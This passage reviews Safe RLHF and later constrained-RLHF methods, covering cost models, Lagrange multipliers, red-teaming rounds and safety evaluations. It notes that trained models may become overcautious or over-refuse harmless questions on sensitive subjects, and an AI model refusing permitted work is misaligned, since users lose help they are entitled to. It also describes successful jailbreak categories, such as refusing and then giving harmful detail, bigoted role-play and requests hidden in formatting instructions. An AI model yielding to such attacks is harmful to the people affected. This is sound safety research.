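To test this, Dai and colleagues had annotators relabel the first round's responses with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. InstructGPT's contractors had agreed on about 73% of their overall preferences, so asking for a single preference does not always produce such low agreement. Most of the prompts in Dai and colleagues' experiment concerned safety, where helpfulness and safety conflict more often.

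The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels themselves. They agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. The first figure is high partly because they accepted a batch of labels only if agreement reached 90%.

Ordinary RLHF on the combined labels made the model notably more helpful, but improved harmlessness significantly less than Safe RLHF did. Both the training objective and the labels differed in that comparison, so the labels' contribution can't be separated out. The labelling scheme came from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset by several of the same researchers, in which helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with the safety labels. This is further evidence that the two questions measure different things.

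### The cost model and its zero point

The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, by minimising

$$L_C = -E\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big)\big] - E\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term trains the model to give the more harmful response a higher cost. The second trains it to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

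Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 2 and a safe refusal a cost of $-2$. The first term is then 0.02 and the second is 0.25. If both costs rise by 3, to 5 and 1, the first term stays the same because the difference is still 4. The second rises to 1.32 because the refusal's cost is now positive when it should be negative.

Dai and colleagues explain the second term as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero. An unsafe response is more harmful than this one and a safe response is less harmful, so the cost model can learn from both kinds of label with the same mathematics.

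When the researchers trained a model on the first round's comparisons without the safety labels, its scores separated safe from unsafe responses only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. The full cost model reached 95.62%, and also ranked pairs more accurately (74.47% against 69.5%). The researchers then dropped the comparisons instead and used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, but harmlessness improved far less. A classifier may give the policy too little information about which of two unsafe responses is worse.

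In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues call the limit on average cost a "relaxed" form of their original rule, which applied to every response. They also describe the limit as a setting that lets training "overshoot the constraint". A limit below zero requires the average to clear zero by some margin, which partly makes up for dropping the stricter rule.

A limit on the average cost can still allow many unsafe responses. If every safe response had a cost of $-10$ and every unsafe one a cost of $+10$, a limit of zero would allow up to half the responses to be unsafe, and a limit of $-3$ would allow up to 35%. The team used a limit of zero in the first round and $-3$ in the other two.

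### Three rounds of training

In each round, the latest model generated three to six responses to every prompt, and annotators labelled them. The team then trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning. Labelling and checking took about three weeks per round, and training took 10 to 20 hours. The labels cost about $70,000 in total.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
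| Model that wrote the responses | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| New red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Unsafe share of the responses in those pairs | 51% | 30% | 11% |
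| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The researchers started red teaming because the model had learned to handle most of the safety prompts from public datasets. They attacked the model themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the existing set had missed.

The successful attacks fell into four groups. In the first, the model refused and then gave harmful detail anyway. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but went on to discuss knives and guns. The second group asked the model to play a bigoted character. The third asked it to list the advantages of something harmful, and Beaver-v2 explained the benefits of restricting access to education. The fourth hid the request inside formatting instructions, such as an order to write a Python program that judges government officials by race.

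Dai and colleagues attribute all but the first group to the model's general tendency to follow instructions, which was also InstructGPT's main problem. Beaver-v3 refused in each of their published examples.

The first round had no new red teaming, but many of its prompts came from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected against Anthropic's models. The later rounds added attacks on the current model, which is closer to what the InstructGPT paper proposed. Because the first round already included adversarial data, comparing it with the later rounds cannot show what would have happened with ordinary prompts alone.

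### The results and how far they reach

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the team converted the results to scores on the Elo rating system used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Beaver-v3's response about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

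The fall from 53% to 2% is too large to be an accident of labelling, and it is good evidence that the whole procedure worked on prompts of this kind. It is less clear how well it would work on other kinds, because the evaluation set resembled the training data. The set combined prompts the team had written for the 14 harm categories that also defined the training labels, prompts from public datasets that had not been used for training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase.

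Even if the team kept those red-team prompts out of training, the same researchers wrote both them and the training prompts, using the same tricks against the same models. Dai and colleagues do not give a separate failure rate for each part of the set. They also did not have new attackers search the finished model for weaknesses. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, new attackers found failures that the regular contractors had missed.

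The helpfulness ratings do not rule out over-refusal. Most of the evaluation prompts concerned safety, and on such prompts raters may prefer a long, polite refusal to a poor answer. In the published examples, Beaver-v3 explained its refusals and sometimes suggested where to get support, which is better than a bare refusal. But the ratings don't measure how often the model refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects. More than a quarter of the training prompts were unrelated to safety, which may have limited over-refusal.

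All the conversations had a single turn, so the experiment did not test attacks spread over several messages, which remained the most successful kind in later tests by Liu, Jiang and colleagues. The model was also small, even for 2023. Dai and colleagues note that the newer Llama 2 might have given better results, and that they lacked a large set of high-quality demonstrations.

The way the researchers chose the final models may have slightly inflated the results. Long training against a learned reward or cost can lead to overoptimisation, so they compared versions from different points in the same run, using human ratings on a small test set and automatic scores, then ran the full evaluation only on the best. They selected models for the competing methods in the same way, so this should not have favoured Safe RLHF in particular.

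Comparing the rounds does not isolate the effect of red teaming either. Dai and colleagues write that red teaming helped make the models more harmless, which is plausible, but the second round also brought a stricter limit, a new cost model and more labelled data. The multiplier's learning rate quadrupled, and the weight on preserving the original instruction-following data fell from 8 to 2. The KL penalty measured distance from Beaver-v1 instead of Alpaca-7B, so the policy could move further from Alpaca-7B. Any of these changes could have reduced harm without red teaming.

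### Why the cost model's accuracy fell

In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or unsafe. The figure fell to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third. Each round had a new cost model and new test data, so the drop does not mean that one model got worse. Accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%.

There were probably too few red-team prompts to explain the fall in the cost model's accuracy alone. They made up about 9.5% of the second round's prompts. Suppose they made up the same share of the test data, and the cost model was still 95.62% accurate on everything else. Even if it had misclassified every response to a red-team prompt, its overall accuracy would have been 86.6%, higher than the 84.54% it achieved.

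The responses had probably become harder to judge. Alpaca-7B had little or no safety training, so many of its harmful answers probably complied openly. After a round of training, the remaining failures included refusals that went on to give harmful detail, like Beaver-v1's answer about murder weapons. These are much closer to the boundary between safe and harmful, and annotators may have disagreed about them more often. From the second round, the team also added a term that discouraged very large scores, which may have affected the classification.

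How good these percentages are depends on how many of the test responses were unsafe. In the third round, only about 11% of the responses in the labelled pairs were unsafe. If the test data had the same mix, labelling every response safe would have been correct about 89% of the time, more often than the cost model's 85.88%. If half the test responses were unsafe, 85.88% would be a respectable accuracy.

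The paper does not give the mix for each round, but it reports that a single cost model, trained and tested on balanced data from all three rounds, reached 85.83% accuracy, so the method clearly learned something about harm. The share of unsafe responses that each cost model missed would be more useful than its overall accuracy, because those errors leave harmful answers unpenalised.

### The comparison with seven fixed weights

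To test the value of adjusting the multiplier during training, Dai and colleagues also trained models on the reward minus the cost times a fixed weight. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF outperformed them.

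This result needs explaining because, in theory, a fixed weight can reach the same optimum as a constraint. The best weight may have been between two of those tested, such as 2 and 5. Alternatively, changing the weight during training may itself help. A high multiplier could reduce harm early on, and a lower one could then leave more room for helpfulness once the model had met the limit. Dai and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they report that the multiplier fell after the model met the limit, which is consistent with it.

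The training formulas suggest a third possibility: the fixed-weight models may have drifted further from the starting model, which would make them more prone to overoptimisation. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by $1+\lambda$ but keeps the KL penalty at full strength, whereas the formula for the fixed-weight models has no such division. If those models trained with the same KL setting, a fixed weight of 5 gave the combined score six times as much influence relative to the KL penalty as a multiplier of 5 did in Safe RLHF. A fairer comparison would tune the KL penalty separately for each weight.

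The paper does not state which round this comparison belongs to, but it was probably the first. The neighbouring comparison with ordinary RLHF used first-round responses, and the results of both appear against the same curve of fixed-weight models. The accompanying graph of the multiplier also comes from the first round. If the comparison does too, it took place before the team had done any red teaming. It would then be evidence that a constraint helps on a mixture of ordinary prompts and old attacks, but not evidence of whether a constraint is more or less useful once people start attacking the current model.

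### Results from other researchers

Dai and colleagues released their code, labelled data and red-team prompts, so other groups have been able to test parts of the method. In the first of these tests, reported in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) sampled five Beaver-v1 responses to each of 2,000 *BeaverTails* prompts and scored them with learned reward and cost models. Beaver-v1's average cost was $-11.64$, compared with $+10.63$ for a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Its average reward was also lower, at 0.39 against 1.78.

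This confirms the safety gain but not the gain in helpfulness. The comparison is imperfect, since the other model was based on Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 on the original LLaMA, and no people judged the responses. Still, Beaver-v1's average cost is far below the limit of zero used in its training. Costs from different models and prompts may not be on quite the same scale, but the gap suggests that training made the model more cautious than the limit required. Avoiding such excess caution was one of the main reasons for using an adjustable multiplier.

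Another group's results cast doubt on the Lagrange multiplier's advantage over fixed weights. *RED* (2024), a paper on assigning rewards to individual tokens, includes two baselines trained on the Safe RLHF data. One uses a Lagrange multiplier, and the other appears to use a fixed weight. When training started from LLaMA, the multiplier baseline gave safe responses 67.23% of the time, compared with 50.25% for the fixed-weight baseline. The fixed-weight baseline was safer when training started from Llama 3, at 58.21% to the multiplier baseline's 51.58%.

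For both starting models, the safer method earned less reward, so neither method was better on both helpfulness and harm. A different fixed weight or a different limit might have changed the order again. A convincing comparison would need to match the methods on helpfulness and then measure which one does less harm.

The multiplier adjusts automatically, but the limit can still need tuning for each model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* ran the released code with its published settings but used a limit of $-4$ for a Llama model and $+0.8$ for a Qwen model. The Llama model's average cost was already low before training, so a lenient limit would have had little effect. The Qwen model needed a more permissive limit. A limit of $+0.8$ lets the average response fall on the unsafe side of the cost model's boundary, so it no longer has the plain meaning that a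 limit of zero was supposed to have.

### The missing two-by-two experiment

To find out how the two remedies work together, an experiment would have to vary each of them separately. That requires four groups of models, and Safe RLHF supplies only some of them:

| | No new red teaming | Red teaming of the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | Seven models, probably from round 1 | None |
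| Adjustable multiplier | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, with other changes |

All four groups should start from the same model and train for the same number of rounds, with equal numbers of prompts and labels. The two groups without red teaming would get extra safety prompts written by people who had not seen the model's responses. In the other two, red teamers would attack each group's own latest model, because models with different training may fail in different ways. The fixed weight would need to be tuned as much as the limit.

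Suppose the model with neither remedy gave harmful responses to 20% of the test prompts, red teaming alone reduced this to 10%, and the constraint alone reduced it to 12%. If each remedy removed the same proportion of failures with or without the other, using both would give a rate of 6%. A rate of 2% would mean the remedies reinforced each other, perhaps because red teaming corrected the cost model and the constraint then applied the corrections widely. A rate of 10% would mean the constraint added nothing to red teaming.

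Red-team prompts raise the average cost, which tightens the constraint even when the limit stays the same. This effect alone could make combining the remedies appear beneficial. The experimenters could control for it by training the cost model on the red-team prompts but using the same reinforcement learning prompts in all four groups. They could then train two more models to measure the added effect of using the red-team prompts in reinforcement learning too.

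New attackers should test all the finished models without knowing which is which, using conversations of several turns as well as single prompts. The test would also need harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so that a model could not score better simply by refusing more. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

A later paper, *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tests two cost models with each of two training objectives. With Safe RLHF's own cost model and multiplier, human judges rated 64.0% of responses safe. Replacing only the multiplier with a fixed penalty raised this to 70.3%, and replacing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%. The quality of the cost model therefore mattered at least as much as the way training used it, which is a reason to expect that better adversarial data would help. But the experiment did not vary red teaming, so it does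 not test this directly.

The data that Dai and colleagues released would make part of the missing experiment easy to run. Researchers could train one cost model with the 1,100 red-team prompts and another with the same number of other safety prompts, then compare their accuracy on new attacks. The full experiment would need new red teaming, because the released attacks targeted Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, which were both trained under a constraint. Nobody attacked the fixed-weight models, so the data doesn't show where they would have failed.

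## Later experiments with constraints on harm

Later researchers mostly kept Safe RLHF's data and its separate reward and cost models, but changed how training uses the cost. They did this because a model can meet a limit on average cost and still give some unsafe answers, meeting the limit in training does not guarantee that the finished model meets it, and adjusting a multiplier takes extra computation and can make training unstable. Most of the new methods beat Safe RLHF in the researchers' own tests, but those tests used small models and often relied on judges closely related to the training data.

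### Penalising each unsafe response

Peng and colleagues, who described safety compensation, removed it by counting every negative cost as zero before taking the average. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), maximises

$$E\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max(c(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A very safe response now adds nothing to the total, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. Peng and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ can grow without limit, this is equivalent to requiring every response to have a cost of zero or less.

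A language model never quite meets that requirement, so $\lambda$ only rises in RePO. Each update adds a multiple of the average positive cost until $\lambda$ reaches a cap, and with enough training RePO therefore ends up with a fixed weight. The cap was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

In theory, RePO should also cause less over-refusal than an ordinary penalty. In the earlier example of a harmless question on a sensitive subject, an ordinary penalty of 5 cut the probability of answering from 88% to 38%. Under RePO, the answer and the refusal both count as zero cost, so the probability stays at 88% whatever the weight. But this works only if the cost model gives the answer a cost no higher than zero. If it wrongly gave the answer a cost of $+0.2$, a weight of 15 would cut the probability of answering to 27%.

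Peng and colleagues trained both models on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, using Dai and colleagues' first-round reward and cost models. In the results below, the cost model evaluated responses to test prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4o evaluated responses to 100 of those prompts and about 420 from other sources.

| Starting model | Further training | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
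|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO left less than half as many unsafe responses as Safe RLHF, as measured by the cost model, without lowering the average reward. In the test of safety compensation described earlier, which was repeated five times, about a third of responses were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF, compared with only a few in each batch of 128 for RePO.

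RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of that alone. For the Llama model, RePO's learning rate was two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's. RePO also scaled its reward signal down to a twentieth, which gives harm more influence, and the listed settings for Safe RLHF include no such scaling. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from these other differences.

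### Testing the limit before release

Safe RLHF can finish training with its average cost above the limit, and the average on the training prompts may be lower than on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test that a model must pass before release. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

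1. The developer divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set, then chooses a cost limit $\tau$ and an acceptable probability of error $\delta$.
2. Training maximises reward under a deliberately strict constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation must not exceed $\tau$.
3. The trained model answers the $m$ prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers.
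4. From the average score $\bar c$ and the standard deviation $s$, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

5. If $U$ is at or below $\tau$, the developer can release the model. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, a standard tool for estimating an average from a sample. Chittepu and colleagues used 4,000 safety prompts and a $\delta$ of 0.1, which makes $t$ about 1.28. If the standard deviation were 10, the bound would be about 0.2 above the measured average, so with a limit of zero, a model with a measured average of $-0.3$ would pass and one with $-0.1$ would fail.

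The procedure guarantees at most a 10% chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is over the limit. This does not mean that 90% of the model's responses are safe, or even that a model that passes is 90% likely to meet the limit. If every model a developer trained were slightly over the limit, the test would reject most of them, but any that passed would be over it.

Step 2 uses a strict constraint because training reuses the same prompts many times, which makes their average cost look better than it is. The strictness may also explain much of HC-RLHF's advantage over Safe RLHF. With the recommended settings, a batch of 128 responses and a standard deviation of 10, the constraint requires an average cost about 5 points below the limit. Safe RLHF with a limit of $-5$ might therefore have done about as well. HC-RLHF also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original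 Safe RLHF, which used PPO.

Chittepu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4o mini rated the HC-RLHF version of a Llama model more harmless than the Safe RLHF version 46 times and less harmless 29 times, with 25 ties. It rated the HC-RLHF version more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times. These samples are small, but the results for a Qwen model were similar.

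To check the guarantee, the team ran the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model, and the procedure never released a model that was over the limit. That result fits the promised error rate of 10%, since 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time at that rate and more often at a lower one. However, every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. In another experiment with five limits between 0 and $-12$, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five, but the team ran each case only once.

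A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used to fix the zero point. The statistical test can show that the average cost is below zero, but nothing in the cost model's training makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful outputs.

The guarantee also assumes that the safety prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Suppose attacks make up 2% of the safety prompts and lead to responses with an average cost of 10, while the average for all other prompts is $-1$. The overall average is $-0.78$, well within the limit. If users learn that these attacks work and send them 10% of the time, the average rises to $+0.1$ and the same model exceeds the limit.

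Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this and mention attackers who adapt as one cause. A developer could put many red-team prompts in the safety set so that the guarantee covers that harsher mix, but it would still not cover kinds of attack that nobody had collected. In 2026, Chittepu and other researchers proposed another method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Such a constraint can limit the share of very harmful responses, which an average may hide.

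### What "certifiable" covers

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty, but applies it to the average cost. It maximises

$$E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \max\big(E[c(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big)$$

together with the usual KL penalty, and keeps $\lambda$ fixed. The penalty is zero whenever the average cost is within the limit $d$.

A developer can therefore choose any weight that is certainly large enough, without finding the exact multiplier. In the earlier two-answer example, a limit of $-0.8$ allowed the harmful answer 10% of the time, and the correct multiplier was 2.1. An ordinary fixed penalty with a weight of 5 would reduce the harmful answer's probability to about 0.03%. With the rectified penalty, any weight above 2.1 gives exactly 10%, because the penalty disappears as soon as the policy reaches the limit.

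The certificate is a theorem about this objective. If rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the policy that maximises the objective gets at least as much reward as the best policy under the original constraint, and exceeds the cost limit by no more than $\epsilon$. If it exceeded the limit by more than $\epsilon$, its penalty would be greater than $R_{\max}$ and its total would be negative. The best policy under the original constraint has no penalty, so its total would be higher, provided its average reward isn't negative. If that average could be negative, the same argument would need $\lambda$ to be twice as large.

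The theorem covers only the average cost, according to the cost model and on the training prompts, of a policy that maximises the objective exactly. It leaves out the KL penalty and does not limit the cost of any particular response, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. The researchers acknowledge this when they write that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". RePO addresses this problem by rectifying each cost before averaging.

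The results also differed from the theorem, according to which a higher weight $\lambda$ should not reduce the reward below that of the best constrained policy. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to 30, every response fell within the safe range, but many became much less helpful. When they let $\lambda$ vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. They therefore still had to tune the weight, which they did by trying several values.

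### A new cost model and its jailbreak results

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also introduces a new cost model, made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 2,500 prompts and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, including jailbreaks and harmless text on sensitive subjects. The researchers argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave a high cost to the reply "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it."

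They also argue that training on comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero merely because another response is safer. In their example, one safe response has a cost of $-0.9$, and a second safe response is repeatedly ranked as more harmful. With two comparisons for every safety label, the second response gets a cost of about $+0.1$. But Dai and colleagues' formula counts the safety labels again in every comparison, so the ratio of comparisons to labels is one to one. The second response's cost would then be $-0.45$, which still counts as safe. The example therefore does not show a flaw in Safe RLHF's cost model as published, although the complaint about alarming words may still be right.

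The researchers tried 120 jailbreak prompts that they had not used in training. Their model gave 106 safe responses and the Safe RLHF model gave 22. However, they scored the responses with their own cost model, which they had also trained their policy to satisfy. The prompts came from the same team as the cost model's training data, and nobody adapted the attacks to the finished model. By what seems to be the same measure, their model gave twice as many safe responses as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure.

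Human comparisons showed a smaller advantage. On 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, people judged the new model's response more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. They also preferred the new model for helpfulness, by 602 to 503. These results support the claim that the new model is safer, but they do not confirm the nearly fivefold difference in safe responses to jailbreaks, because they combine jailbreaks with other prompts.

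The comparison between the cost models is also hard to reconcile with other work. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 responses (9.4%) from the Safe RLHF model as safe. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Dai and colleagues' first-round cost model rated 90.6% of the first-round model's responses as safe. Different prompts or versions may account for some of this gap. The way the researchers converted the scores could also have contributed, because the original cost model can return any number, whereas *Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows that model's scores as values between 0 and 1.

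### Cheaper ways to handle the multiplier

Adjusting $\lambda$ during reinforcement learning requires keeping several large models in memory. It can also make training oscillate, because a high multiplier makes the policy overcautious, the multiplier then falls, and harmful answers return. In February 2026, researchers proposed optimistic primal-dual training to dampen these oscillations. Optimistic methods generally use the latest change in the slope to anticipate the next one, instead of reacting only to the current slope.

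Another approach finds the multiplier before training begins. Du and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that uses an explicit formula for the best value of the Lagrangian at each $\lambda$. With the notation used earlier, it is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,E_x\Big[\log \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda d$$

The right multiplier is the one that makes $D$ smallest. The only model in the formula is the starting model, so a developer can estimate $D$ by sampling responses from that model and scoring them, then train the policy once with the multiplier that makes the estimate smallest. In the two-answer example, $D$ is smallest at 2.1, the value that repeated updates approached. The estimate may be poor when $\beta$ is small, since a few rare responses with high scores can then dominate the sum.

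Several methods also replace reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the more training has raised a response's probability relative to the starting model, the higher that response's implied reward. The constrained version by Liu, Zheng and Sun, whose tests of Beaver-v1 appeared earlier, still needs separate reward and cost models. It scores responses with both, builds new comparisons from reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and runs DPO on those comparisons.

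Du and colleagues reduced the number of trained models from three to two. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives a helpful policy $\pi_r$. They then train the final policy $\pi$ on the harm comparisons by minimising

$$-E\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

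where $y_w$ is again the more harmful response. The loss falls as the final policy makes the more harmful response less likely than the helpful policy did. In the two-answer example, the helpful policy favours the harmful answer by 7.4 to 1. The costs differ by 2, so with $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\beta = 1$ the training divides those odds by $e^{4.2}$, or about 67. The result is 1 to 9, the same as under the constraint.

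Du and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and, in the main version of their experiments, fixed $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so they enforced no limit on harm. A second version continued from the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ and adjusted the multiplier using one of Dai and colleagues' public cost models. This adjustment took less than an hour. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the fixed version did worse than Beaver-v3 but ran on a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, which Du and colleagues say was too small for Safe RLHF. The adjusted version did better than the fixed one but still worse than Beaver-v3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, both versions scored higher than the other models tested.

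Du and colleagues also prove that, if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well, the excess cost shrinks as the number of training rounds and labels grows. But the bound depends on the number of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of realistic size. The proof treats each prompt and response separately, so labels for one harmful answer do not help with a similar one. Real models generalise between similar answers, but the theorem does not establish how well.

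Another version collects new comparisons during training and favours responses that the existing data covers poorly. This resembles adversarial data collection, except that it looks for unfamiliar responses, whether or not they are harmful. Du and colleagues analysed this version mathematically, but their main experiments tested only the versions that use existing data.

Peng and colleagues also tested SACPO, a DPO method that trains for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate stages. The cost model rated 80.7% of responses as safe when SACPO's developers had trained Alpaca-7B, but only 53.7% when Peng and colleagues applied the same settings to Llama 3.2. Settings that suited one model evidently left the other far less safe, which shows the risk of fixing the weight. An adjustable multiplier is meant to avoid this problem.

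### Applying the limit without retraining

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and use the reward and cost models while it is answering. The simplest way is to write several complete responses and choose the best. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes a version that picks the response with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\max\big(c(x,y)-d,\;0\big)$$

Because this rule compares individual responses, it supports a stronger guarantee than the training objective. If at least one candidate meets the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. Even if 70% of a model's answers to a prompt were harmful, ten independent attempts would include at least one harmless answer about 97% of the time. With ten candidates, the researchers' system chose safe responses more than 90% of the time, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

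The method requires generating ten times as much text, and it still depends on the cost model. If the cost model rates some harmful responses as safe, generating more candidates makes the policy more likely to produce one. The researchers' analysis likewise shows that more candidates may stop helping once the scores contain errors.

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, applies the trade-off while the model is writing instead of choosing between finished responses. This could avoid generating responses that are then discarded, but it requires scoring incomplete text, when it may not yet be clear whether the answer will become harmful. With either approach, a developer could use new adversarial data quickly by retraining the cost model but not the language model.

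### Limiting reward instead of harm

Constraints in RLHF can also address problems other than harm. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used them to stop training from pushing a learned reward too far. They considered systems that combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality. A higher score from one of these models goes with better text only up to some level, beyond which overoptimisation sets in.

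If human ratings improve only until a reward model's score reaches 6, but ordinary RLHF continues to 9, a constraint could hold the score near 6. The Lagrange multiplier would reduce that reward model's influence at that point. Moskovitz and colleagues found that these turning points, where ratings stop improving, depend on how strongly the reward models correlate, so a developer cannot safely find each one separately. Keeping the scores within their useful range improved the results, and a further method searched for the turning points during a single training run.

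This is evidence that constrained optimisation can limit reward overoptimisation, but it has little bearing on harmful requests. A model whose reward stays at the ideal level could still follow a harmful instruction if the reward model scores obedient responses higher. Limiting optimisation may also help with cost models, because lowering the average cost from $-5$ to $-15$ might exploit errors in the cost model without making the responses any safer. RePO gives the policy no credit for reducing a cost that is already below zero, which may help to prevent this.

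### Shared data and related judges

The four main studies evaluated their models in different ways:

| Study | Policy size (parameters) | Training data | Judges | Prompts from outside the training data | Over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | Safe RLHF prompts, with its reward and cost models | The training cost model, GPT-4o | About 420 from four other collections | None |
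| Chittepu and colleagues | 1.5 and 3 billion | Comparisons by the Safe RLHF team | The training reward and cost models, GPT-4o mini | Prompts from the Safe RLHF code repository | None |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | 7 billion | Safe RLHF's policy-training setup, plus 2,500 new labels for the cost model | Its own cost model, people | 120 jailbreaks, XSTest | XSTest |
| Du and colleagues | 7 billion | Safe RLHF comparisons | Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | None in the main experiments |

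All four depend on work by the Safe RLHF team, so they are not independent evidence that constraints work. If that team's annotators overlooked a kind of harm, the cost models would probably miss it too, in both training and evaluation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is less exposed to this problem because it collected new safety labels, although its own cost model was also used for both training and evaluation.

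In Peng and colleagues' results, safety ratings depended partly on the judge. On test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, their cost model rated 96% of the Alpaca-based RePO model's responses as safe, and GPT-4o rated 94% of a sample of 100 as safe. For the Safe RLHF model, the figures were 91% and 81%. The cost model therefore gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o to models trained with it, but both rated the RePO model as safer.

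The source of the prompts mattered more. Across the four outside collections, GPT-4o rated about 67% of the RePO model's responses as safe, compared with 44% for Safe RLHF and 18% for the original Alpaca-7B. These prompts were harder for every model, and training also helped less with them. Compared with Alpaca-7B, RePO reduced unsafe responses by 88% on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset and by about 60% on the outside prompts, while Safe RLHF reduced them by 63% and 32%.

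RePO did worst on everyday physical dangers, with only 49% of responses rated safe. One of these prompts asked for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. It contains a dangerous false premise rather than an openly malicious request, much like the prompts Ouyang and colleagues hoped adversarial data would help with.

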